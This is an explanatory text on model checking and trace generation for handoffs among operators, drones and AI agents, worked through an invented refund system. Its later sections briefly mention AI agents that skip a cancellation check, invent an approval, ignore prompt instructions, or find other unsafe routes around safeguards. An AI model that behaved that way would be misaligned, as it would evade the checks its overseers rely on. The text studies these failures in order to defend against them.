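Revill used the method on a search and rescue mission with a group of small fixed-wing drones. A model of the whole mission, including its commander and many supporting activities, had so many interactions that the effect of a single failure was hard to pick out. Revill therefore kept only the operator, the drones and the environment. The operator starts the mission, assesses the objects that the drones find and recalls the drones. Each drone searches, and tracks any target it finds. The environment presents objects for the drones to detect.

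Revill then inserted seven failures into the drones' search loop, first one at a time and later together:

- autopilot failure
- a fault in a control surface, such as a rudder
- loss of GPS
- departure from the permitted area
- loss of the link to the ground station
- loss of the link to the payload, such as a camera
- arrival at the fuel limit much earlier than expected

Each failure had a planned response. For example, a drone that lost GPS would try to reconnect for 20 seconds, then cut its throttle and make a controlled crash. A drone that lost its ground link would try to reconnect for two minutes, then land.

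Some inconsistencies appeared only when Revill put the failures together. A drone that left the permitted area would clear its old waypoints, in case they were wrong, before returning to its launch site, but a drone that lost its payload link would return without clearing them. Each response was sensible in isolation, but Revill had modelled the same manoeuvre in two different ways.

The fuel limit, which pilots call "bingo fuel", is the point at which a drone has just enough fuel left to reach its landing site. A drone at this limit was supposed to return, or to land at once if it had too little fuel to get back. *Verification and Validation of Behavior Models using Lightweight Formal Methods* (Giammarco, 2017) describes a trace from this model in which a drone reaches its limit and then finds and starts tracking a new target. Revill describes a slightly different problem, in which a drone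 turns back right after finding a possible target. The code in the thesis permits both because reaching the fuel limit is one of several possible events in each pass through the search loop, and another pass can follow. Both sequences need two passes, so a run at scope 1 would miss them.

The trace exposes a decision that nobody had made. Giammarco offers three possible requirements:

- The drone sends the operator the target's last known location and continues home.
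- The drone asks the operator for permission to track the new target.
- The drone tracks only targets that it found before reaching the limit.

They conflict, so the designer has to choose. The second creates a handoff from the drone to the operator, and the drone's fuel is running out while it waits for an answer. Rule 5 would then require a deadline and a fallback, and the obvious fallback is to continue home.

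Revill considered two bolder responses. When a person's life is at stake, the operator could let the drone continue tracking until it runs out of fuel. Or the nearest drone could relieve it, which is a handoff from one machine to another. The fuel limit would then have to allow for the relieving drone's journey, whose length changes constantly as the drones move.

In the code for the relief option, the nearest drone always arrives after the request, so no trace can contain an unanswered request or a relieving drone that is itself short of fuel. Revill leaves the choice of drone and its reaction to later work. These are the handoff's acceptance and fallback, so the model cannot yet provide much evidence about whether the handoff would work.

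### Findings from other models

In one of several findings from other students' models in Giammarco's overview, a first responder gives rescue medication to an unconscious overdose victim without knowing that somebody has already given a dose. Under the proposed requirement, any bystander who gives the drug must put a wristband on the victim showing the amount and time. The wristband is a good answer to rule 4 because the information stays with the patient even if the bystander has left or is too upset to explain.

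In another model, an order was stuck waiting after a cancellation, much like the unsettled refunds. This led to a requirement that every transaction end as either cancelled or delivered.

A third finding is harder to interpret. A drone on a disaster relief mission reports that its status is acceptable, and the operator then orders it to abort for no apparent reason. Rule 7 protects the operator's right to do this. A real operator might have a reason that the model omits, such as a warning about other aircraft, or might have misread the report. The modeller could separate these cases by adding the possible reasons as events, and then decide whether an abort without any of them should remain possible.

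### When a constraint hides a failure

Generated traces often include some that could never happen, which the modeller removes by adding constraints. *Mission Scenario Generation and Characterization to Support Acquisition Decisions* (Giammarco, 2019) describes a model of a US Navy and Marine Corps platoon equipped to attack ships. The platoon might deploy or fail to deploy, stay concealed or be exposed, and be fully or only partly capable of its mission. At scope 1, the model produced 105 scenarios, and the constraints cut these to 22.

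Some of the constraints were logical and others were simplifying. Philips (2024) explains in *Exposing Bad Behavior in Operational Systems* that a logical constraint removes outcomes that break logic, while a simplifying one removes outcomes to focus the analysis. Simplifying constraints are more dangerous because they may remove possible outcomes.

Suppose an analyst of the original refund system adds the constraint that customers do not cancel while a case is pending. The constraint holds in nearly all cases. It cuts the 14 traces to nine and removes all three in which the system pays after a cancellation. Someone reading the remaining nine would find one silent approver and conclude that the system handles cancellations correctly.

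A constraint can also describe something the designer intends but nobody has built. The count of 25 for the repaired procedure assumes that the approver cannot answer once the case has moved to the duty manager. If the button in the approver's email still works, both people could approve the refund, and the agent might pay twice. The constraint would hide this breach of rule 1 unless somebody tested the button.

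Mistakes that permit too much are easier to catch. In Revill's listing for GPS loss, the vertical bar that should separate a failed reconnection from a successful one is missing. As printed, the code makes the success follow the failure, so a drone can crash, reconnect and return to its launch site. Anyone who reads that trace will notice that something is wrong with the model. A constraint that is too strict is harder to notice because it removes the trace that would have looked wrong.

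Giammarco had few experts available to check the model's constraints, and describes those in the study as "only examples" of what one might apply. The reduction from 105 scenarios to 22 therefore shows how much constraints can remove, but not whether all 83 removed scenarios should have been removed. A modeller can switch each constraint off, run the model again and read the traces that return. This is worth doing for every simplifying constraint, because reading 83 scenarios is a small burden compared with missing a failure.

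### Who reads the traces

The tool can generate a trace without establishing whether the behaviour in it is acceptable. Giammarco's slides on the 2019 study give an example from a different model, in which a drone carries medicine to a patient on a vessel. In one trace, the drone drops the package before it has found the vessel. The drone may have malfunctioned, or the operator may have sent the command too soon. Or the operator may have known from an emergency beacon that the vessel was close, and dropped the package early so that the drone could get home. The first two explanations call for a safeguard, while the third describes behaviour that might be worth adding to the procedure. Someone who knows how such missions work has to choose between them.

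Finding surprising traces seems to require less expertise than judging them. The student who modelled the double dose of medication was in high school. *Intuitive, NPS-Developed Behavior Analysis Tool Now Accessible to the Public*, an article from the US military news service DVIDS, reports that interns on a four-week, part-time programme found many unexpected behaviours. It is less clear how many of these would have mattered in a real system.

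Philips gives an example that better shows the work involved. Two uncrewed underwater vehicles each survey half of an area around a data cable, then meet to exchange information. In one outcome, the first vehicle hits an undetected object and stops communicating. The second completes its own half, reaches the meeting point and receives no message. It treats the first vehicle's half as still needing a survey, goes there and hits the same object.

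The second vehicle took over the task because it received no messages, which meant it also lacked the information needed for a safe takeover. The programme had chosen this behaviour, giving priority to completing the survey over having the second vehicle identify the targets it had already found. Philips suggests offsetting the second vehicle's track to make another collision less likely, and notes that a model of a single vehicle would not have exposed the problem.

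The model still had 4,617 outcomes after Philips removed the illogical and irrelevant ones. Reading them all in a 40-hour week would leave about 30 seconds for each. A subject expert and a modeller instead started with an outcome in which both vehicles were lost and worked back through the individual tasks to find out why. This took one week and cost $6,000, on top of the four weeks and $30,000 spent building the models.

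Philips gives a 0.7% chance of a catastrophic collision during a 24-hour mission, a 50% chance that the second vehicle then passes close enough to hit the same object, and a replacement cost of $1.5 million. If that cost is for one vehicle, the expected loss from the second collision is about $5,250 per mission, and a change that prevented it entirely would repay the $36,000 after seven missions. These are the programme's own estimates for one favourable example, but few studies of such modelling measure its benefits. Philips cites a review of 847 papers on model-based engineering, in which 360 mentioned its potential and two reported a measured result.

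Software can narrow the search further. Quartuccio (2018) lists suspicious patterns, such as an authorisation that comes before its request, or an action without the fuel to perform it. Monterey Phoenix can mark every trace that violates a stated condition, and Revill used this feature to debug the drone models. For the refund system, one condition would be that no payment follows a cancellation. A model checker can search for violations of such rules automatically, but a person still has to know which rules to write.

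### AI agents and what a complete set leaves out

In July 2026, the school's description of Monterey Phoenix listed new applications in cybersecurity, risk analysis, real-time systems and probabilistic modelling. AI agents raise a different problem from these applications. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a thesis from the same school, Fasano and Silva (2026) point out that AI-based autonomy introduces behaviour that "cannot be exhaustively predicted".

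Exhaustive modelling is still useful for AI agents, because repairing the procedure removes the failures that occur even when the refund agent follows its instructions perfectly. Repairing the procedure cannot prevent an agent from skipping the cancellation check or inventing an approval.

For this second kind of failure, Fasano and Silva recommend explicit requirements for what a system must never do, and a separate software component that continues to enforce them when developers update the AI. The bad traces are a useful source of these requirements. In the refund system, for example, the payment software could block payment on any cancelled case, whatever instruction the refund agent sends.

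## Checking the rules with a model checker

Reading every trace is practical when there are 14, but not when there are thousands. A model checker automates the search. Given a procedure model and a rule, it either shows that no trace the model permits breaks the rule or returns a counterexample, which is a trace that breaks it.

### How the search works

A model checker needs a set of variables, a starting state and the transitions that lead from one state to another. The model in this section follows the repaired refund procedure and adds path 7, on which a person takes a case from the refund agent. It has six variables, all illustrative:

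- `agent`, `approver` and `manager` are each true when that party believes it holds the case.
- `approval` is not requested, waiting, approved, edited, rejected or expired.
- `cancelled` and `paid` are each true or false.

A case starts with `agent` true, `approval` at "not requested" and everything else false. Each transition has a condition and an effect. For example, if `approver` is true and `approval` is "waiting", the approver can approve. This sets `approval` to "approved", `approver` to false and `agent` to true.

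The program applies every possible transition to the starting state, then to each state that results, and so on. It checks each new state against the rule and skips any state it has already visited. The search ends when no transition leads to a new state. A loop in the procedure leads back to states the program has already visited, so the search covers any number of repetitions, whereas trace generation stops at its scope. If a state breaks the rule, the program returns that state and, as Bolton and colleagues describe, every state on the way to it.

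### Writing rules as formulas

Temporal logic adds words about time to ordinary statements about variables. "Always" means now and in every later state, and "eventually" means now or in some later state. With an arrow for "if … then", three rules for the refund system become:

- Rule 1: `always (exactly one of agent, approver, manager)`
- Rule 5: `always (waiting → eventually (answered or manager or cancelled))`
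- No payment after cancellation: `always ((cancelled and not paid) → always (not paid))`

Here `answered` means approved, edited or rejected. The refund agent keeps finished cases, so rule 1 still makes sense after a payment.

A shorter version of the last rule, `always not (cancelled and paid)`, would be wrong because it would reject three of the original 14 traces. In those three, the customer cancels after receiving the money, which is harmless.

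A counterexample to rule 1 ends at the moment when two parties, or none, hold the case, while a counterexample to rule 5 goes on forever. In the original procedure, the approver can stay silent forever, so the model checker returns a trace that reaches the waiting state and stays there. The repaired procedure passes only if the analyst adds the assumption that the 24-hour deadline arrives. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an approval after ten years would satisfy the formula. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking agent workflows that offers a stricter form, which requires a response within a set number of steps.

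The order of events is also easy to get wrong. *Agentproof* includes an example policy, labelled as deployment approval, that requires an approval to follow each deployment. A workflow that deploys software first and gets approval afterwards would pass. The intended rule is presumably that no deployment happens until somebody has approved it.

This risk remains when a language model writes the formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on translating ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the language models' translations had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but a formula with the wrong meaning can still look correct and run without an error.

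Rule 7 requires only that a person can take control back. "Eventually" is too strong because it would require that someone does, so the rule uses the logical operator "possible", which means that at least one continuation leads to the stated condition. The rule becomes `always (not paid → possible (approver or manager))`. Bolton and colleagues describe a similar check, which proved that a human operator of a medical syringe pump could get from each of the pump's 54 interface states to every other.

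### A takeover during a payment

Rule 1 fails in the refund model. The following counterexample concerns a $250 refund, and `manager` and `cancelled` stay false throughout.

| Step | Event | `agent` | `approver` | `approval` | `paid` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The case arrives | true | false | not requested | false |
| 1 | The agent asks for approval | true | false | waiting | false |
| 2 | The approver opens the request | false | true | waiting | false |
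| 3 | The approver approves | true | false | approved | false |
| 4 | The approver takes the case back while the agent is paying | **true** | **true** | approved | false |
| 5 | The payment goes through | true | true | approved | true |

The rule breaks at step 4, when two parties believe they hold the case. At step 5, the money goes out even though the approver may have taken the case back because the receipt looked forged.

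One repair is for the payment software to keep a single record of who holds each case and check it in the same step as it pays. A takeover then either comes before the payment and blocks it, or comes after, and the software notifies the approver that the money has gone. This is better than having the agent check for a takeover just before it pays, which would leave the same gap as the cancellation check did.

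The agent may still briefly believe it holds the case, which breaks rule 3, but it can no longer act on that belief. Rule 1 should now refer to the record, since the record determines who has authority.

### How the number of states grows

Three yes/no beliefs, six approval states, and yes/no values for `cancelled` and `paid` give 8 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 192 combinations for one case. Two cases give 192 × 192 = 36,864, three give 7,077,888, and four give about 1.36 billion. Some combinations can never occur, such as a payment on a rejected case, but the number that can occur also multiplies with each added case, which is known as the state explosion problem.

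Small additions to the model can also multiply the number of combinations to check. The payment software's record can name any of three parties, so including it triples the 192 combinations to 576. In *Agentproof*, checking for a response within k steps requires k + 2 extra states, so a 24-hour deadline counted in hours could multiply the original 192 by 26, to 4,992.

The remedies all have a cost:

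| Remedy | Effect in the refund model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check one case alone | Returns to 192 combinations | Misses failures that involve two cases, such as approving the wrong one |
| Symmetry: ignore which of several identical cases is which | Cuts three cases from 7,077,888 combinations to 1,198,144 | Invalid if the system treats cases differently, for instance by priority |
| Partial-order reduction: skip orderings that cannot affect the result | Explores two unrelated cancellations in one order only | Saves little where order matters, as with a cancellation and a payment on one case |
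| Symbolic model checking: process whole sets of states together | Avoids storing each combination separately | Can still run out of memory or time |
| Abstraction: leave out detail | Replaces 500 possible dollar amounts with "above $100 or not", for 384 combinations instead of 96,000 | Misses errors in the omitted detail, and can raise false alarms |
| Compositional checking: check each party against assumptions about the others | Avoids building the combined model | The conclusion depends on every assumption being true |

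Bolton and colleagues note that even with the most efficient techniques, a model checker can only handle systems up to a certain size. For handoffs, it is usually best to start with abstraction, because the rules depend on who holds control and what they have approved, and seldom on exact amounts. If the model leaves out the comparison between an amount and the threshold, the analyst has to test that comparison separately, since a typing error that set the threshold at $1,000 would not appear in the model.

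### Comparing the machine with what the operator believes

Checking rule 3, on agreement about who holds control, requires a model of what the operator believes. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) represents the automation and the operator's mental model as two sets of states and transitions. A model checker then searches for a sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

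Researchers have applied model checking to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. In one mode, the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot has set. As Rushby explains, a "capture" mode activates automatically when the aircraft nears its target altitude. A pilot who misses the change may misjudge what the next adjustment will do. According to Bolton and colleagues, the models reproduced conditions in which an aircraft can climb past its cleared altitude and into another aircraft's airspace.

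In a telephone example from their review, the caller believes they can put anyone on hold, but the telephone does not allow this for emergency numbers.

1. The caller rings a friend. Both models have the caller connected to the friend.
2. During the conversation, the caller becomes worried about the friend and puts them on hold. The models still agree.
3. The caller rings 911 and reaches an operator. In the caller's model, the hold button is available. In the telephone's model, it is blocked.
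4. The caller presses hold to pass the operator's advice to the friend. The caller's model moves to the friend, but the telephone stays with the operator.

The mismatch begins at step 3, but the caller cannot discover it until step 4, when the friend may urgently need the advice. Each feature is reasonable on its own. Callers want to use hold, and an emergency operator should not lose a caller because of it.

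The hard part is finding out what operators believe. Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that people's mental models are incomplete and unstable, so a tidy diagram of one may be wrong. Javaux, whom they also cite, starts from everything an operator needs to know and lets the rarely used parts fade. This approach makes sense for handoffs because operators are likely to forget the knowledge needed for a rare takeover first.

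An analyst can also check the display alone. In another example from the review, a drug pump was supposed to show one of three messages whenever it was delivering medicine, and at no other time. Model checking showed that pressing a function key could replace the message while delivery continued. This check cannot establish that a nurse would be misled, but it takes less work and requires no guesses about what the nurse believes. It makes sense to do it first, because a display that hides who or what is in control needs fixing whatever the operator believes.

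### A pilot and a software copilot

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, verified a software copilot and the team it forms with a human pilot on short flights over a city. In one scenario, tall buildings make GPS unreliable. The copilot detects that GPS readings differ from those of two other position sensors and tells the pilot, who agrees or disagrees. In another scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot aborts the landing, the copilot suggests alternatives, and the pilot chooses one.

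The researchers wrote down what the pilot and the copilot would each do, and used a tool called AGREE to prove nine properties of the team from those statements. One property is that if the pilot disagrees that the active sensor is unreliable, the active sensor does not change. This method, called compositional checking, takes the statements as given, so the researchers also had to show that the copilot behaved as stated. The copilot was a set of if-then rules in a language called Soar, so they built a program to translate the rules for a model checker, nuXmv, and ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing.

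The work exposed nine errors: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the behaviour expected of the pilot. Several involved the interaction between the pilot and copilot. The copilot had no rule for the pilot's agreement or disagreement, which other software was handling, and it missed the pilot's choice after an aborted landing. It also recommended switching to another sensor without checking that the new one was reliable.

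One mistake in the translation gave a variable the wrong type, so the model checker passed every property it should have rejected. An analyst can guard against this by including a few rules that the system certainly breaks and confirming that the model checker rejects them.

The study provides no evidence about rule 5, because the team proof assumes that the pilot answers every alert about an unreliable sensor. One of the nine proved properties, that the pilot responds to these alerts, follows directly from this assumption. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers to future work.

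They also gave nuXmv a description of how the aircraft behaves, based on a flight simulator. Without it, the counterexamples included an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle, and sensors that failed and recovered before the copilot could diagnose the fault. The first case is unrealistic, but the second could well happen if an aircraft loses GPS between tall buildings and regains it on leaving them. A description that rules out the second case may hide a real failure.

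### A list of properties for systems of AI agents

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) proposes general models for systems in which several AI agents share a task. It deals with failures between agents, such as two agents that keep delegating the same task to each other.

The paper's host-agent model describes the agent that deals with the user. This agent works out what the user wants, divides the job into sub-tasks, assigns them to other agents or tools, and combines the results. The task-lifecycle model follows each sub-task from creation to completion or failure, through states such as "ready" and "dispatching". The paper's first version, from October 2025, lists 17 properties for the host agent and 14 for the task lifecycle. A later version lists 16 and 14.

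Two host-agent properties closely match handoff rules. In the notation, `AG` means "always, on every possible path" and `AF` means "eventually, on every possible path".

- `AG(A2A_Call → AF(A2A_Response))`: every call to another agent eventually receives a response. This resembles rule 5 but has no deadline and no fallback.
- `AG(CL.invoke(EE, prot, payload) → VM(EE))`: the host agent gives a task to an outside agent or tool only if that agent or tool has passed validation. This limits who can receive control.

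Allegrini and colleagues describe how the properties would counter various attacks, but leave deriving a model from an agent system's code, and checking it, to future work. Their list is a useful starting point for writing rules, but it provides no evidence that any deployed system follows them. It also needs editing before use, because one lifecycle property allows a sub-task to enter "dispatching" only from "ready", which conflicts with two others. Checking the list against even a small model would probably have revealed this conflict.

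### What a proof can cover when one party is a language model

Unlike the Soar copilot, a language model has no set of rules that a program can translate, so a proof about a six-variable model might seem to have little bearing on a real refund agent.

The usual approach is to leave the language model's choices open. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify, a system that models the software coordinating the agents as a finite set of states and treats the language model inside it as an oracle that may give any answer. The model checker then explores every action that the software would let the language model take. If a rule passes this check, it holds whatever the language model does, so replacing the language model with a newer one does not affect the proof.

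Suppose a rule says that cancelled refunds must not be paid, and the only protection is an instruction in the refund agent's prompt. The oracle that represents the language model can ignore the instruction, so the model checker returns a counterexample. If the payment software blocks payment of cancelled refunds, the rule passes. The model checker therefore separates the rules that the software enforces from those that depend on the language model following instructions, which is probably the most useful thing it can do for AI agents.

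*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) checks agents whose beliefs and plans are written out in code. It allows any combination of inputs from the outside world and verifies that the agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. This gives a guarantee about the agent's decisions but not their effects. If the agent is a language model, the guarantee covers only what the surrounding software lets through, not the model's decisions.

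*Agentproof* automatically extracts a workflow graph from four common toolkits for building agents. Xavier and colleagues tested it on 18 workflows they had written themselves, deliberately including some faults. It found structural defects in five, including a brainstorming workflow that could never end. It also found that ten had no human approval step, though some of those tasks arguably didn't need one. In one workflow, it detected a missing review that ten random runs had not revealed. These results show what the tool can detect, but not how common such faults are in practice.

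The tool's basic check for human approval only tests whether the workflow contains a human step. The optional version is the right one for handoffs because it checks that every route to a sensitive action includes a human step. For the LangGraph toolkit, the default method identifies human steps by looking for "human" in their names. It would miss a human step called "manager_review" and would presumably count an automated step called "humanise_reply" as human. Someone should therefore compare the extracted graph with the real workflow before trusting a pass.

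Rules that require something to happen are harder to prove. An oracle may do anything, including nothing, so rule 5 fails unless the software has a timer. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language in which developers describe a whole workflow and automatically derive each agent's program. These programs cannot deadlock, meaning they cannot all get stuck waiting for one another. But the case where a language model answers too late or never is left for future work, as it was for the pilot. An evaluator should therefore check whether any such proof assumes that everyone answers.

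A system can also obey every prohibition and still be useless. A survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of agents handling transactions, where safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the survey rates the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak. It also places AgentVerify among the studies at high risk of bias, and finds no method that is sound, complete and scalable and also preserves meaning and usefulness.

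People are no easier to model than language models. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* argues that verifying a complete human-robot system is unrealistic, partly because people vary and adapt, and that a formal model should make its assumptions about them explicit. In the refund system, the approver should therefore also be free to do anything the software allows. The division then looks like this:

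| A model checker can prove, if the software enforces it | It cannot prove |
|---|---|
| No payment follows a recorded cancellation | The agent recognises that "I'll keep the shoes after all" is a cancellation |
| No refund above $100 goes out without an approval | The agent's summary gives the approver the facts they need |
| An unanswered request moves to the duty manager after 24 hours | The duty manager makes a good decision |
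| Only the recorded holder of a case can pay it | The agent hands over a case that it does not understand |

Some entries in the left-hand column depend on entries in the right-hand one. The payment software can block a cancelled refund only if the cancellation has reached its records. If customers cancel by writing to the agent, a language model has to interpret the message first, and the proof doesn't cover that step. The proof would cover cancellation if customers used a button that writes directly to the records.

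## Adding human error and miscommunication to the model

The checklist for the Predator's consoles was safe when followed, but skipping it once was enough to stop the engine. A model checker that assumed the pilot always followed the checklist would have found no fault.

A model that lets the approver in the refund system do anything the software permits covers such mistakes, but many useful rules fail in it. The rule "no refund goes out on a forged receipt" fails immediately, and the designer learns nothing from the counterexample. Designers can often learn more by asking how many mistakes it takes to break a rule when the person otherwise follows the procedure. To answer that, they need a description of how the person should perform the task and a systematic way to add mistakes.

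### Describing the task

The Enhanced Operator Function Model is a language for such descriptions. Bolton and Bass (2017), in *Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM)*, explain that it breaks a goal into activities, and activities into smaller ones, down to single actions such as pressing a button. Each activity can have three conditions:

- The precondition must be true before the person starts the activity.
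- The repeat condition must be true before the person does it again.
- The completion condition is true once the activity has achieved its purpose.

In the invented refund system, the approver's main activity might be "answer a request". Its precondition is that a request is waiting, and its completion condition is that the request has an answer. The approver opens the request, checks the receipt and gives an answer, in that order. To answer, the approver does exactly one of approving, editing or rejecting. A larger activity, "clear the queue", repeats while requests remain.

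The language has ten ways of combining the parts of an activity, and the choice can affect safety. Bolton and Bass describe a study of a landing checklist in which one model made the pilot follow the items in order and another allowed any order. In the second model, the pilot could arm the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, before opening the landing gear doors. The spoilers might then deploy too early and cause a hard landing.

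An extension for teams adds shared tasks and messages. A message is an action by one person that changes what others remember hearing.

Software translates the description into a form that a model checker can explore together with a model of the machine. At any moment, each activity is ready, executing or done, and the conditions determine when it can change state. Writing the description can itself expose problems. For example, encoding the troubleshooting instructions for a heart pump revealed that the patient's manual did not specify which end of a battery cable to disconnect.

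### Generating mistakes

The translation software generates mistakes by adding moves that the correct procedure forbids. For example, "check the receipt" can go straight from ready to done, which means the approver skipped it. A counter rises with each mistake, and when it reaches a maximum chosen by the analyst, the model allows only correct moves. If a rule passes with a maximum of one, no single mistake of the modelled kinds can break it, wherever in the task the mistake occurs.

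Earlier methods either altered single actions or altered whole activities to imitate lapses of attention, and each found failures that the other missed. *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* (Bolton, Molinaro and Houser, 2019) combined the two. The table applies its categories to the approver, with invented examples.

| Mistake | Example | Does the repaired refund procedure prevent harm? |
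|---|---|---|
| Omission | The approver never checks the receipt | No |
| Intrusion | The approver presses "approve" before reading the request | No |
| Restart | The approver starts again and approves the same case twice | Only if the software ignores the second answer |
| Delay | The approver leaves the request unanswered | Yes, the duty manager takes over after 24 hours |
| Wrong value | The approver means to enter $25 and enters $250 | No |
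| Wrong target | The approver approves the neighbouring case | No |
| Misremembering | The approver judges the case by the previous customer's receipt | No |

Of these, only the delay already appeared in the repaired procedure's 25 traces. The repair did not protect the shop from an approver who answers promptly but wrongly.

Bolton and Bass advise starting with a maximum of zero mistakes and raising it one at a time. The code printed in the 2019 paper permits a further mistake while the counter is "less than or equal to" the maximum, so if the counter starts at zero, the code allows one more mistake than the analyst chose. Anyone who reuses the code should therefore run the zero case and confirm that it produces no mistakes.

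Bolton and colleagues tried maximums from 0 to 16 mistakes on three artificial tasks designed to produce as many states as possible. The number of states rose roughly linearly with the maximum, whereas it had risen exponentially with the older method that altered single actions. However, each extra permitted mistake added about 56 states to a task with one action, 4,500 with two, and 30 million with four. The length of a procedure is therefore likely to be a greater obstacle than the number of mistakes. A more compact translation once cut a model of a medical pump from 4,072,083 states to 15,388, but it doesn't yet work with the 2019 method.

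### A correction made too quickly

The systems that Bolton and colleagues rechecked included a radiation therapy machine modelled on the Therac-25. It treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays. The X-ray mode needs a beam current about 100 times greater and a device that spreads the beam. X-ray treatment without the spreader could deliver a lethal dose.

When the model allowed one operator mistake, the model checker found a dangerous trace. The operator selects X-ray mode by accident, corrects the selection and starts the treatment before the machine has finished updating its settings. The patient then receives the X-ray beam without the spreader. A careful operator would make the same correction, and the danger arises because the machine accepts the treatment command while its settings are still inconsistent.

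The repaired machine checks its power level before it allows treatment. Like the proposed block on mismatched levers in the Predator, this protects a hurried operator as well as a careful one. The 2019 method found the original fault in 2.71 seconds, after visiting 702,048 states. In the repaired model, it visited 685,632 states in 2.74 seconds and found no single mistake that could cause the same harm.

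The second system was a pump that delivers pain medicine. A single mistake could lead to a wrong prescription, so the repair required the practitioner to review the prescription before the pump delivered the medicine. Confirming the repair took almost three hours and covered about 1.2 billion states. Each of the older methods had found one of these two faults and would have missed the other.

### A valid clearance for the wrong target

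The third case is the most relevant to handoffs because it involves an approval. An Apache helicopter crew flies between friendly targets on one side of a border and hostile targets on the other. Before firing, the pilot must read out a location over the radio and receive confirmation. The flight computer stores up to four locations and displays two at a time.

In the model, friendly fire was impossible if the pilot made no mistakes. Bolton and colleagues then allowed mistakes at one activity or action at a time. In 56 checks, which took just over 34 hours, they found 39 mistakes that could lead to friendly fire.

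The 39 cases are less varied than that number suggests, because in 23 of them the pilot does something else instead of requesting clearance. Two are cases of firing at the wrong moment, which no checklist can prevent. In the six most useful cases, the pilot misremembers the location, reads out the wrong one, receives a valid clearance for it and fires at the friendly target in front of the helicopter. These cases match the profile of real Apache incidents. In another case, the pilot skips the request and relies on an earlier clearance.

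These failures break rule 6, because the approval doesn't cover the target that the pilot fires on. The same thing would happen in the refund system if an approver allowed one payment and the agent made another. Software could prevent both by attaching each approval to a specific location or case and refusing any action that doesn't match. Bolton and colleagues had no Apache to test their counterexamples on, so it is unclear how many of the other failures could happen in a real one.

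### One heading and two pilots

People also make mistakes when they speak and listen. *Model Checking Human–Human Communication Protocols Using Task Models and Miscommunication Generation* (Bolton, 2015) cites an analysis of more than 12,000 air traffic incident reports, 73% of which involved problems passing on information. Pilots guard against this by reading instructions back to the controller. Bolton examined how many miscommunications such a procedure can withstand.

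In the model, an air traffic controller radios a new heading to two pilots, one flying the aircraft and the other monitoring. The main rule is that when the heading change is complete, the heading in the cockpit window must match the one the controller intended. A second rule requires the change to finish eventually, since a procedure that never finished would satisfy the main rule trivially.

The model has one correct heading and three wrong ones. In any message, the speaker may say a wrong heading, and each listener may hear a wrong one. All errors in a single message count as one miscommunication, so one miscommunication can mislead both pilots.

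Under protocol 1, the monitoring pilot reads back the heading, and the controller repeats the instruction until the read-back sounds right. The flying pilot dials the heading into the window, and the monitoring pilot reads the window aloud. If the heading read aloud matches what the flying pilot heard from the controller, the flying pilot engages it.

A single miscommunication defeats this protocol. Suppose only the flying pilot mishears the controller. The monitoring pilot reads back the correct heading, which satisfies the controller, but the flying pilot dials the wrong one. The monitoring pilot then reads the wrong heading aloud from the window, which is what the flying pilot expects to hear, so the aircraft turns the wrong way. The protocol never requires anyone to compare the heading in the window with the one the monitoring pilot heard from the controller.

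Protocol 2 adds that comparison. The flying pilot dials the heading first, and the pilots check the window against what the monitoring pilot heard. If the two differ, the pilots ask the controller to repeat the heading. If the two match, the monitoring pilot reads back the heading in the window. The protocol withstands one miscommunication but not two. Both pilots can hear the same wrong heading, and the controller can then mishear their read-back as the correct one.

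In protocol 3, the controller also repeats the heading after the pilots' read-back, and the pilots compare it with the heading in the window. This version fails only after three miscommunications: the two that defeat protocol 2, followed by the pilots mishearing the repeated heading as the same wrong one. To save radio time, the pilots also settle any disagreement between themselves, though Bolton notes that real pilots would be more likely to ask the controller.

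| Miscommunications allowed | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Protocol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Passes: 6,410 states, 1.74 s | Passes: 6,282 states, 1.72 s | Passes: 25,893 states, 2.01 s |
| 1 | **Fails**: 75,450 states, 2.07 s | Passes: 60,207 states, 1.80 s | Passes: 35,043 states, 2.52 s |
| 2 | – | **Fails**: 131,614 states, 1.85 s | Passes: 144,305 states, 2.73 s |
| 3 | – | – | **Fails**: 262,423 states, 2.85 s |

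Bolton and Bass later checked another version, in which the flying pilot corrects the window after hearing the read-back. This version also withstood one miscommunication and failed with two.

These searches took seconds, but searches of much larger procedures would take longer. In Bolton's timing runs, each extra permitted miscommunication multiplied the number of states by roughly five to eight. Extra messages take up the time of busy pilots and controllers, so a designer has to weigh the added protection against that time.

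Protocols 2 and 3 fail only when a second mishearing hides the first. This may be more likely than it seems, since a controller who expects the correct heading may be inclined to hear it. In the model, all mishearings are equally possible, although similar-sounding headings are easier to confuse. The study is good evidence about which checks a protocol lacks. However, every message in the model arrives, so the study provides no evidence about rule 5, which deals with offers that receive no answer.

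### Asking an AI agent to restate what it has accepted

A designer could require an AI agent to restate a task before acting on it. Bolton's study involved no AI agents, so this suggestion is an inference from models of human communication.

The agent's restatement should come from the prepared action, much as the read-back in protocol 2 comes from the window, which shows what the aircraft is about to do. In protocol 1, the read-back comes from the monitoring pilot's memory of the instruction. This difference matters because a language model can repeat an instruction word for word and still call the payment tool with a different amount. In the refund system, the payment software could display the case number, customer and amount in the pending payment, along with any unmet condition.

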